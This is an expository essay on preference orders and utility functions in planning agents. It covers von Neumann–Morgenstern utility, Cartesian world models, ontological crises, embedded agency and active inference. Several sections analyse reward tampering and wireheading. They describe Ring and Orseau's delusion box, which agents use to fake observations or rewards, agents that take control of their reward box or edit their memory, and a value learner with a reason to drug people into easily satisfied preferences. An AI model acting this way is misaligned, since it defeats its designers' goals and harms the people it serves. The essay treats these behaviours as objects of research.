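# Value as a preference order: partial, probabilistic and time-dependent valuations in planning agents

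## Preference orders, utility functions and the parts of a planning agent

A planning agent is a system that chooses actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes. Chess programs and robots navigating an office do this, and economists and philosophers often model people the same way. To compare outcomes, the agent needs some representation of what it values. This is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent picks the action whose outcome has the highest number, or the highest number on average if it is unsure what its actions will bring about.

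A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. This assumes that any two outcomes can be compared, that the size of each difference matters and, if the function never changes, that the rankings stay the same. Many agents plausibly don't meet all of these conditions. Researchers in decision theory, AI planning and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they work) therefore also study preference orders, which assume less. A preference order is a relation "at least as good as" between options. It can leave some pairs of options unranked, hold only with some probability, or change over time.

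### The agent model

*Agent*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, models an agent as having five parts. A boundary separates the agent from its environment. Input and output channels carry observations in and actions out. Inside the boundary, the agent has a world model, which represents how observations and outcomes follow from actions, and a representation of values. The fifth part is a planner, a mechanism such as search that uses the world model to predict what each action would lead to and the values to choose among the predictions.

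One example of a planning agent, adapted from *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, is a robot that fetches drinks. Its camera is an input channel, and its wheels and gripper are output channels. Its world model holds a map of the building and a rough estimate of how often the milk has gone off. Its values are Sam's preferences, which rank cappuccino above black coffee and black coffee above tea. The planner runs candidate plans through the world model and keeps the one with the best predicted drink. This division resembles the standard view in philosophy, described in the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values together determine what it chooses.

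Dovetail gives an informal argument for why an agent would have these parts, and treats a proper theorem as work still to do. The argument starts from a system that reliably moves the world to states ranked higher in some ordering, in many different environments. A sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment makes them worse in another, so the system has to use its observations to tell which environment it is in, and that takes something like a world model. The parts need not be cleanly separate, since a real system's world model may be mixed with its planning. The argument requires only an ordering of states, so the agent's values need not be numbers.

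The agent also has an internal state, made up of its memory, beliefs and bodily or computational condition. Even a thermostat has an internal state, which in Poole and Mackworth's example is either off or heating. The room is cold, comfortable or hot, so the thermostat and room together have six possible states. An agent's preferences could concern the room, the thermometer reading or the agent's own condition, and the definitions below work for any of them.

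### Preference orders

$A \succsim B$ means that A is at least as good as B. The relation is a preference order if it is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$). Mathematicians call this a preorder. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written $A \succ B$, if $A \succsim B$ holds and $B \succsim A$ does not. It is indifferent between them, written $A \sim B$, if both hold.

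The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, a sequence of choices, known in advance, that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to get C, then B, then A again, and ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that preferences over stamps and money combine so that some small payment is always worth making for a preferred stamp. If so, a planner with cyclic preferences can lose money in the same way.

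A preference order is complete if every two options are either ranked or exactly tied. It is incomplete, or partial, if some pairs are neither, and such pairs are called incomparable. The Stanford entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Slightly improving one option can show whether the two are tied or incomparable. Suppose the destruction of the pyramids would spare one small tomb. If she had been indifferent, transitivity would force her to prefer losing the pyramids, because the improved option beats the original, which ties with the panda's extinction. If the two losses are incomparable, she may still have no preference. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make the same distinction, between being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana and having no preference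 at all, as some philosophers think is the case with justice and mercy.

An agent seems able to act without complete preferences. Completeness is commonly defended on the ground that agents must act. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the textbook by Poole and Mackworth, argues in its section on preferences that by acting, an agent explicitly or implicitly prefers one outcome to another. But a robot that tosses a coin between two incomparable options has also acted, and so has one that takes whichever option is on the left. An agent that must act needs some rule for choosing, but this could be a rule for cases where its preferences don't rank the options.

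### Histories, policies and lotteries

A planner usually chooses a way of behaving rather than an outcome, because the outcome also depends on the environment. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) gives definitions that make the connection between behaviour and outcomes precise. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a trajectory is a full-length history, ending when the task ends. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, after each history. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which here are trajectories.

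Suppose the robot has one decision to make. Sam asks for a drink, and the robot can make cappuccino or black coffee. Black coffee always works, but the milk is sour one time in five, and then making cappuccino leaves Sam with nothing drinkable. "Sam asks, make cappuccino, milk is sour" is one trajectory. The policy "make cappuccino" yields a lottery with probability 0.8 of a cappuccino and 0.2 of no drink. The policy "toss a fair coin between the two" yields 0.4 cappuccino, 0.1 no drink and 0.5 black coffee, which is an equal mixture of the two simpler policies' lotteries.

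For longer tasks the same bookkeeping runs recursively. Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the policy picks action $a$ after history $h$, and $\rho(o \mid h,a)$ the probability that the environment then returns observation $o$. The lottery over trajectories from $h$ onwards is

$$D^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid h,a)\, D^{\pi}(h \cdot (a,o)),$$

where $h \cdot (a,o)$ is the history with the new action and observation added at the end. The recursion stops at a full trajectory, which counts as a lottery with all its probability in one place. The true $\rho$ belongs to the environment; a planner has to make do with the estimate in its world model.

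So each policy comes with a lottery over outcomes, and an agent compares policies by comparing their lotteries. To do this, it needs more than a ranking of the outcomes.

### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

Dovetail's *Values* gives the simplest case. An agent can go left, which keeps the world as it is, or right, which may lead to something good or something bad. It ranks good above neutral and neutral above bad, and must decide which way to go.

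The ranking does not settle this, even when the probabilities are known. Suppose going right brings the good outcome half the time, and two patients are each offered a treatment with those odds. For one, neutral is ordinary health, good is slightly better health and bad is death. For the other, neutral is an illness that will soon kill him, good is a cure and bad is dying a few days earlier. Both patients have the same ranking and face the same probabilities, but obviously the healthy one should decline and the dying one should accept. The right choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, which a ranking leaves out.

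Dovetail concludes that a bare ordering would not let an agent judge its actions under uncertainty, which is a little too strong as a general statement. If going right led to either the neutral or the good outcome, the agent could choose it from the ranking alone. One lottery is at least as good as another whenever, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that outcome or a better one. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. Neither lottery dominates the other in the left-or-right case, because left has the higher chance of at least neutral (1 against 0.5) and right has the higher chance of good (0.5 against 0). A complete ranking of outcomes thus gives only a partial order of lotteries, and the interesting choices tend to be between lotteries that this order does not rank.

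One way to fill the gaps is to give the planner another rule. It could compare worst cases and go left, or compare best cases and go right. Logicians study such rules under the name "preference lifting", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes as a way to get from preferences between single possible worlds to comparisons of sets of worlds. These rules need only the ranking, but they treat the two patients alike. Under the worst-case rule, the dying man refuses the cure even at odds of a thousand to one in his favour. In some planning problems, a ranking that meets extra conditions is enough to find a best policy without a reward function. The other way to fill the gaps is to have the agent rank the lotteries themselves.

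### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took that second way in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theorem concerns a relation $\succsim$ on all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and four conditions on it:

- Completeness: for any lotteries $p$ and $q$, either $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$.
- Transitivity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
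- Independence: for any $r$ and any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, $p \succsim q$ if and only if $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$.
- Continuity: if $p \succsim q \succsim r$, then some mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

The relation meets all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

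Independence is the most important condition. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, you prefer an apple to a banana and are offered a choice of two coins with the same chance of landing heads. Heads gives you an apple on the first coin and a banana on the second, while tails gives you chocolate on both. Independence requires you to prefer the first coin, whatever that chance is, because the chocolate is the same either way.

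People's choices do not always satisfy the independence axiom. The textbook by Poole and Mackworth recounts the paradox that Maurice Allais presented in 1953. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the sure million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the $5 million gamble. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance shared by both options, which pays $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second, so independence requires the same choice in both. This counts against the theorem as a description of people, but much less against using it to build a planner, which need not share our preference for certainty.

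Continuity can also fail. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent that treats some event as an unacceptable risk, so any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery with none. Continuity requires some mixture of a very good outcome and the unacceptable event to be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, but for this agent no such mixture exists.

The proof is constructive and shows what the utility numbers mean. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) illustrates it with holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village, in that order of preference. Paris, the best outcome, has utility 1, and the village, the worst, has utility 0. By continuity, there is some probability of Paris at which you are indifferent between going to Rome for certain and a gamble that sends you to either Paris or the village. The utility of Rome is defined as that probability, so if you are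 indifferent at 0.7, Rome has utility 0.7.

Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of Rome or the village. By independence, you can replace Rome with the gamble you consider equally good, a 0.7 chance of Paris and a 0.3 chance of the village. The result is a 0.35 chance of Paris and a 0.65 chance of the village. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is better, so you prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any preference order that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, because numbers are completely and transitively ordered and averages behave as independence and continuity require.

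Only the choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If another function $v$ represents the same preferences, it must also make Rome equal to the 0.7 gamble, so

$$v(\text{Rome}) = v(\text{village}) + 0.7\,\bigl(v(\text{Paris}) - v(\text{village})\bigr).$$

The same holds for every outcome, with its own break-even probability in place of 0.7. Hence $v = a\,u + b$ with $a$ positive, and $u$ is unique up to positive scaling and shifting. Multiplying $u$ by 4 and adding 1 gives Paris utility 5, Rome 3.8 and the village 1, and changes no choices. A transformation that only preserves the order of the outcomes can change choices. Squaring the original utilities, for example, gives 1, 0.49 and 0. A 60% chance of Paris (otherwise the village) has expected utility 0.6 on both scales, so it loses to Rome before the squaring and beats Rome after it. It is therefore meaningful to say that Rome is 70% of the way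 from the village to Paris, but not that one outcome has twice as much utility as another.

The mathematics of the theorem is not in dispute. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formalised the proof for machine checking in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, and Li did so in a different proof assistant, Lean. But as Dovetail's *Ideal agent* points out, the result is only about behaviour. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions chooses as if it computed expected utilities, but it might not store a utility function anywhere.

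### What the theorem takes for granted

The function $u$ is defined on a set of outcomes that has to be fixed in advance, but an agent that learns may stop describing the world in terms of those outcomes. Dovetail notes that a change in the world model can leave the old value function meaningless, with no sensible way to carry it over to the new model. This is called an ontological crisis.

Completeness is an explicit condition. It is stringent because it covers every pair of lotteries, including pairs the agent will never face. Someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Bowling and colleagues mention that in 1962 Robert Aumann worked out versions of the theory without completeness.

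Each preference is also definite, in that $p \succsim q$ either holds or does not hold for any two lotteries $p$ and $q$. The probabilities in the theorem apply only to outcomes, not to the agent's preferences. A single relation therefore does not capture the preferences of a traveller who would pick Rome over Paris on seven mornings out of ten, or who thinks it 70% likely that she would enjoy Rome more.

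The theorem also uses a single preference relation that is not indexed by time. As Dovetail observes, it covers a collection of independent choices rather than behaviour over time. A traveller who ranks Paris first on Monday and Rome first on Tuesday can satisfy all four conditions on both days and still buy a ticket to Paris on Monday, then pay to exchange it on Tuesday.

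## What a preference can be about: the world, observations, internal states and actions

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over lotteries over outcomes, but it doesn't specify what an outcome is. The drinks robot's preferences could be about what Sam drinks, what its camera shows, what it believes about Sam's drink, or which buttons it presses. All four preferences can lead to the same behaviour when everything works normally, but the behaviour differs when the robot can interfere with its own camera or memory.

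### Cartesian world models

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an online essay on agent foundations, sorts agents by what they value. It supposes a sharp boundary between agent and environment, called Cartesian after Descartes's division between mind and matter. Environment states ($E$) lie outside the boundary and internal states ($I$) inside it, and observations ($O$) and actions ($A$) pass between them. Four maps connect these objects:

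- *observe* gives the probability of each observation in each environment state.
- *orient* gives the probability of each new internal state, given the latest observation and the current internal state.
- *decide* picks an action, given the internal state.
- *execute* gives the probability of each new environment state, given the current one and the action.

Suppose Sam has asked the robot for a drink and the milk is sour, which the robot doesn't know. The environment state $e$ includes the sour milk. The internal state $i$ includes Sam's request and a belief that the milk is probably fine. One time step then runs

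$$a = \textit{decide}(i), \qquad e' \sim \textit{execute}(e,a), \qquad o \sim \textit{observe}(e'), \qquad i' \sim \textit{orient}(o,i).$$

The robot decides to make cappuccino. The environment moves to a new state $e'$, in which Sam is holding a cup of undrinkable cappuccino. The camera shows Sam grimacing, and the robot's new internal state $i'$ includes the belief that the milk has spoiled. The next step starts from $e'$ and $i'$.

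The partially observable Markov decision process, the standard planning model for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world, fits this scheme. The agent's internal state is a probability distribution over environment states, and *orient* is Bayesian updating.

The essay gives each utility function a type $T$, which lists the kinds of object it ranges over. If $c_t = (e,i,a,o)$ records all four objects at step $t$, and $c_t|_T$ keeps only the ones in $T$, the agent maximises

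$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} U_T\bigl(c_t|_T,\,t\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the argument $t$ allows the valuation to change with time. The same classification works for a preference order. An order is environment-based if the agent is indifferent between any two courses of events that contain the same environment states, however much they differ in what the agent saw, thought and did. The definitions of observation-based, internal-based and action-based orders run the same way.

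A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, is environment-based. In the essay's version, it acts only through a computer. $E$ contains every way the universe could be, $O$ every image a 1080 by 1920 monitor can show, and $A$ every keystroke and mouse movement. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips in $e$. It will never see most of these paperclips, and it learns about them only to the extent that what appears on the screen, such as the news, is accurate.

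Twitch-bot is action-based. It has one possible observation (an empty one), one internal state and two actions, twitching and not twitching. Twitching at the first step has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, regardless of any effect the twitch has on the world, so the best *decide* map always outputs a twitch.

Some valuations mix the types. A utilitarian who also refuses to lie, whatever the consequences, values both environment states and actions. The essay treats akrasia, or weakness of will, as a mixture of type $\{E,I,A\}$ in which a person pursues good outcomes in some mental states and values only carrying out a habitual action in others. This reproduces the behaviour, but it makes the habit something she prefers while in that state. Weakness of will usually means acting against one's preferences, which the model cannot represent because its agents always maximise.

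### The delusion box

A robot whose preference is to observe Sam with a cappuccino could satisfy it by holding a photograph in front of its camera. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this kind of shortcut with a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent and can rewrite every observation before the agent receives it. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

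Ring and Orseau compare four idealised planners with unlimited computing power. One is a reinforcement-learning agent, which values a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

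$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent may wait until it is 91% sure. The threshold is below 100% whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so higher earnings below that maximum only delay the switch.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. If the box can satisfy the condition in three observations and the real task takes ten steps, the agent will use the box as soon as $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its own inputs, so it programs the box to output something predictable. Both agents blind themselves because they replace the whole observation, while the reinforcement-learning agent overwrites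 only the reward and can still observe the world.

The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which values histories that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It can learn from observations it writes for itself that the box exists, but nothing about the world behind the box, so it has a reason to leave the box off. Yet its utility function, like the others, takes only the history of observations and actions as input. An observation-based agent therefore doesn't always gain by faking its inputs, but it does if it could write itself a sequence that would score as well as anything it is likely to receive from the world.

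Ring and Orseau call these results "statements", support them with "arguments", and give proofs for only some of them. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to discover the box. Their most limited claim is that a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows its true environment will not use the box consistently.

An internal-based agent has more shortcuts than an observation-based one. A robot that values believing that Sam has a cappuccino could use the photograph, because a fake image also changes its beliefs, or it could edit its memory directly. An observation-based robot would usually have no reason to edit its memory. AI researchers call both kinds of shortcut wireheading, after the idea of putting wires into the brain's pleasure centres. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* objects that the word lumps together two different agents, each of which is simply maximising what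 it values. The question of whether twitch-bot is wireheading has no sensible answer, which suggests that the concept is confused, but the observation-based and internal-based robots both still fail a designer who wanted Sam to have a drink.

### Utility computed from the world model

An environment-based agent still learns about the world only through its observations, so it needs a way to value states it can't observe directly. In 2012, Hibbard published a solution called a model-based utility function. The agent uses its history to infer a model of the environment, then computes utility from the state of the modelled environment. When the robot considers the photograph plan, it uses a model that contains the camera, the photograph and Sam. It predicts that Sam will have no drink, so the plan scores badly even though the robot knows what the camera would show.

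Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a related design by Daniel Dewey. If an agent's reward comes from a box that evaluates what is happening in the world, and the agent maximises the box's future output, it has a reason to take control of the box. Dewey's agent instead uses the box as it is now to score the predicted outcome of each plan. A plan to hack the box would then have to score well on the unhacked box. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this change removes the problem when many other fixes fail.

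It seems to me more accurate to separate two problems here.

An agent that judges plans by its current utility function has no reason to tamper with that function, but it could still tamper with its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent applies a fixed utility function to predicted observations, and it still uses the delusion box to alter them. To avoid both kinds of tampering, an agent needs a fixed utility function that takes the modelled world as its input.

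This approach only works under certain conditions, one of which is an accurate model. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates this with a pistol lying on a table. If Hibbard models it as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He adds that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading.

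The utility function must also refer to the right things in a model the agent has yet to learn. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent meant to learn what humans want would reliably identify the humans. Object recognition that is only decent on average could lead back to wireheading. If the robot's concept of "Sam with a cappuccino" is a pattern in camera images, a photograph satisfies it, and the robot's preferences are still about observations.

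The last condition is that the things the utility function refers to stay in the model as the agent learns.

### When the world model changes

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies what happens when an agent's goal is defined in terms of one model of its environment and the agent switches to another. He calls such a model, including its states and objects, an ontology. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it faces an ontological crisis and cannot plan towards its goal until it resolves the crisis.

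De Blanc's proposal is to translate the new states into old ones. Let $U_0$ be the utility function on the old states, and let $\phi(s' \mid s)$ be the probability with which new state $s$ corresponds to old state $s'$. The new utility function is

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s').$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also defines a map $\psi$ in the other direction, and looks for the pair that makes each model the best possible simulation of the other. For every action, the new model's prediction should nearly match the one obtained by translating the new state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating back. The two models should also agree on what the agent will observe. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the sum.

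He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a best translation that matches the new ends to the old ends, the second cell to the old second and the fourth to the old third. The middle cell corresponds to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each. The right end keeps utility 1 and the other cells have 0, as you would hope.

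The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see the thing it values. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and he did not test it on anything like the move from classical to quantum physics.

The method also needs more than a ranking of states. Suppose the agent had ranked the old second cell first, the right end next and the old third cell below both. The new middle cell is roughly an even gamble between a state better than the right end and one that is worse. As with the two patients, the ranking does not determine whether the gamble is preferable to the right end. An agent that only had a ranking could therefore be left with some options unranked after an ontological crisis.

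Some valuations still apply after an agent's model changes, without any translation. Demski and Garrabrant note that people value things like tables and chairs, which belong to a high-level description of the world, and can go on valuing them when physicists revise the low-level description. Preferences about observations are even less affected by a change of model, since the set of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. Dovetail likewise calls values over observations consistent but "fairly impoverished". Preferences about the environment can lose their meaning when the model changes, but they are harder to satisfy by faking than preferences about observations.

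### Conditional utility functions

What an agent values can also depend on what it finds out. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* represents this with a conditional utility function, which takes an object such as an observation and returns a utility function. A simple value learner watches a person, infers what she wants and then pursues it. Its conditional utility function has the type

$$O \to (E \times \mathbb{N} \to \mathbb{R}),$$

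from observations to utility functions over environment states and times. If the robot sees a new guest turn down coffee and ask for tea, it acquires a utility function that ranks worlds where the guest has tea above worlds where the guest has coffee. The essay's imprinting-bot resembles a duckling: the first thing it sees determines what it will try to imitate.

When the agent is unsure what it has found out, the essay suggests that it should use the utility function for the most probable possibility rather than average over all of them. This has an obvious drawback. If the robot thinks it 60% likely that the guest enjoys coffee and 40% likely that coffee makes the guest seriously ill, it will serve coffee. The reason to accept this drawback is that an agent that averages has more opportunity to gain by influencing which values it ends up with. Demski and Garrabrant give an extreme example,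 in which a drug makes people care about nothing except taking it. An agent that values satisfying human preferences could have a reason to hand out the drug, because the new preferences are so easy to satisfy.

Making a utility function conditional does not by itself remove this incentive. A function that takes an observation and returns a utility function over environment states contains the same information as a single utility function over pairs of observations and environment states. An agent that maximised the utility of the pair would try to bring about a convenient observation. The essay tentatively suggests that the agent should treat whatever it conditions on as settled with probability one, so that influencing it is not an option. The protection then comes from how the agent reasons, and the essay describes the implications as still confusing.

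An agent can also make its values conditional on its world model. In the essay's example, Alice values states of a three-dimensional world and then discovers that the world has four dimensions. Her old utility function assigns no value to four-dimensional states. If her values were conditional on the world having three dimensions, she can recognise that they no longer apply and work out what to value instead. The essay concludes that agents with conditional values resist ontological crises. But conditional values help only if Alice already has a utility function for four-dimensional worlds or some way of arriving at one, and finding such a way is the problem de Blanc was trying to solve.

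### Whether behaviour reveals the domain

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* argues that it is usually impossible to discover what an agent values by watching it. The example is again Alice, who this time values states of the environment and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality.

Everything Alice knows about the world reaches her through observations, so a utility function over observations can reproduce her choices. To account for her refusal to enter the simulation, it must assign a very low value to the observation of entering it. Observations affect her choices only through her internal states, so a utility function over internal states would work too. Alice also refuses drugs that would make her feel wonderful, so this function must assign a very low value to the state of having decided to take them. She would die to save someone she loves, and a utility function over internal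 states and actions can account for this by assigning a very high value to performing the rescue while believing that the loved one is in danger.

The last step follows a general recipe. For any rule *decide*, let $U(i,a) = 1$ if $a = \textit{decide}(i)$ and 0 otherwise. An agent following the rule gets the maximum utility at every step, so its behaviour is optimal. The recipe works for every agent because it copies the behaviour into the utility function, but for the same reason it explains nothing. The essay therefore suggests choosing the type that gives the simplest description. By this criterion Alice is environment-based, since the other versions need special values for particular cases. Simplicity doesn't always single out one type. If a thermostat's internal state just copies its temperature reading, the observation-based and internal-based descriptions are equally simple.

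Ring and Orseau give a less contrived example in which valuing an observation and valuing the agent's own condition lead to the same behaviour. They consider agents whose code the environment can overwrite. The survival agent values only having its original code. The reinforcement-learning agent values its reward, which is an observation, and can use a delusion box to give itself a reward of 1 for as long as its code is intact. In a simplified case, the only alternative code is a "simpleton" program that makes the box output zeros. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents behave identically if both act optimally.

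An agent's behaviour can sometimes rule out a type of utility function. The essay describes an environment that consists of one switch, which the agent can toggle or leave alone. If an optimal agent always toggles the switch, the agent's utility function cannot be purely environment-based. An agent that preferred one position would stop toggling once the switch was in it.

This inference assumes that the agent is not indifferent between the two positions, and that it values each position on its own and in the same way at every step. An agent that preferred the switch to alternate would toggle it forever, even though its preference was entirely about the environment. The example therefore doesn't rule out an environment-based agent if preferences can range over whole trajectories.

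The essay draws similar conclusions from other patterns. An agent that takes different actions at different times is not purely action-based, and one that cycles through the same internal states when it could have stayed as it was is not purely internal-based. A reader objected in the comments that a utility function equal to zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so no observed sequence of actions can rule anything out. The respondent conceded the point and added the assumption that no two trajectories have the same utility. This is a strong assumption, because the paperclip maximiser is indifferent between any two universes with the same number of paperclips, and even the respondent doubted that simple utility functions over world states would meet the condition. Incomparability makes the inference harder, because an agent that picks arbitrarily between unranked options can also produce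 any sequence of choices among them.

The reader's better suggestion is to check whether an agent prefers $e_1$ to $e_2$ in one internal state and $e_2$ to $e_1$ in another. If it does, its preferences are not purely about the environment. But this check requires knowing all of the agent's optimal policies, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Until an observation-based agent learns that it can fool its sensors, it will act just like an environment-based one, so its good behaviour during that time will not show which it is.

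### Preferences about the agent itself

In a Cartesian world model, an action can change the agent's internal state only through an observation. The action changes the environment, the environment produces an observation, and *orient* turns the observation into a new internal state. The model can represent a robot that looks at a photograph, but not one that opens its own casing and rewrites its memory, because that would change the internal state without an observation. An internal-based agent might find rewriting its memory the most attractive action of all.

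Dovetail's example of a valued internal state is pain. People have preferences about being in pain, and to plan around them they need a world model that includes their own condition and what affects it. The same is true of homeostatic agents, which act to keep bodily variables such as temperature within limits. Ring and Orseau faced this problem when they studied survival, and put the agent's code inside the environment, where other things could read and change it.

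Demski and Garrabrant call an agent in this position embedded, and explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material, so events in it can alter how she thinks.

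This causes trouble for the planner as well as the world model. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and she models herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. The probability of any result $B$ given that she takes the $5 is

$$P(B \mid \text{take } \$5) = \frac{P(B \text{ and take } \$5)}{P(\text{take } \$5)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which is undefined. She has no prediction for the action she rejects, and so nothing to compare the other one with. Demski and Garrabrant treat the question of how such an agent should reason about its options as an open problem.

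Some preferences about internal states do not lead this far. A robot that wants to keep its battery charged can treat the battery as part of its environment and plan as Alexei would. The difficulty grows as the valued state gets closer to the planning machinery. The boundary between an agent and its environment is also partly a choice. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built from language models as a learned core connected to an engineered runtime, with some of the state that controls the agent held outside the core. A preference about that state concerns the agent's internal state if the agent is the whole system, but its environment if the agent is only the core.

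## Three models that place value on observations or internal states

Neuroscientists and planning researchers have built agents whose values concern their own observations, bodily condition or beliefs. Three of these models are detailed enough for a reader to trace how an input leads to an action. An active inference agent has preferred observations, and a homeostatic agent has preferred bodily conditions. An agent with belief-state query preferences follows a user's rules about what to do when it holds certain beliefs.

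### Active inference

Active inference comes from the free energy principle, the theory in neuroscience that all of an agent's perception, learning and action reduces its free energy, a measure of how badly its internal model fits its environment. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain that goals enter the theory as a probability distribution. Besides its ordinary predictions, the agent has a desired distribution over observations, $\tilde P(o)$, which gives better observations higher probability.

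Suppose a small robot senses only whether it is warm or cold, and its desired distribution assigns probability 0.8 to warm and 0.2 to cold. The logarithms of these probabilities act as utilities, about −0.22 for warm and −1.61 for cold. A plan with an even chance of warmth has an expected score of −0.92, one with a 90% chance has −0.36, and one that guarantees warmth has −0.22. Under this score, the robot prefers being warm all the time to being warm 80% of the time, so the 0.8 is not a target frequency.

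Any utility function $u$ over a finite set of observations can take this form. Setting $\tilde P(o)$ proportional to $e^{u(o)}$ makes the log-probabilities equal to the utilities, apart from an additive constant that doesn't affect choices. An observation with desired probability zero would have a utility of minus infinity, like the unacceptable risk that violates continuity.

The agent doesn't choose by this score alone. For each policy $\pi$, which in this literature usually means a fixed sequence of actions, it computes an expected free energy. At a single future step this is

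$$G(\pi) = -\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\bigl[\ln \tilde P(o)\bigr]}_{\text{preference term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\bigr]}_{\text{information term}}.$$

$Q(o\mid\pi)$ and $Q(s\mid\pi)$ are the agent's predictions of the observation and the hidden state, and $Q(s\mid o,\pi)$ is what it would believe about the state after observing $o$. The information term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs about the state after and before the observation, which measures how much the agent expects to learn.

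In each full cycle, the agent makes an observation and uses it to update its beliefs. It then predicts the results of each policy, adds up $G$ over the future steps, and picks a policy with probability proportional to $e^{-G(\pi)}$. If one policy is certain to make the robot warm and another is certain to make it cold, and neither is informative, the robot picks the first 80% of the time. Although the choice rule is random, the underlying order is complete because every policy has a value of $G$.

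The information term can make the robot look before it acts. Suppose one of two rooms is heated, the robot assigns each a probability of 50%, and a panel in the hall shows which is heated. The robot has no preference about what the panel shows. Two policies both end with entering the left room, but one starts with reading the panel and the other with waiting. Their preference terms are the same, but reading the panel would take the robot from 50% confidence to certainty, an information gain of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The policy that starts with reading therefore has the lower expected free energy. After reading the panel, the robot plans again, and entering the heated room now has the lowest expected free energy.

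The agent in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) expresses its preferences as a desired distribution over the hidden states of its learned world model. It does this because its planner works with those states and would otherwise have to translate them back into observations. The agent estimates the information term from the disagreement among several models.

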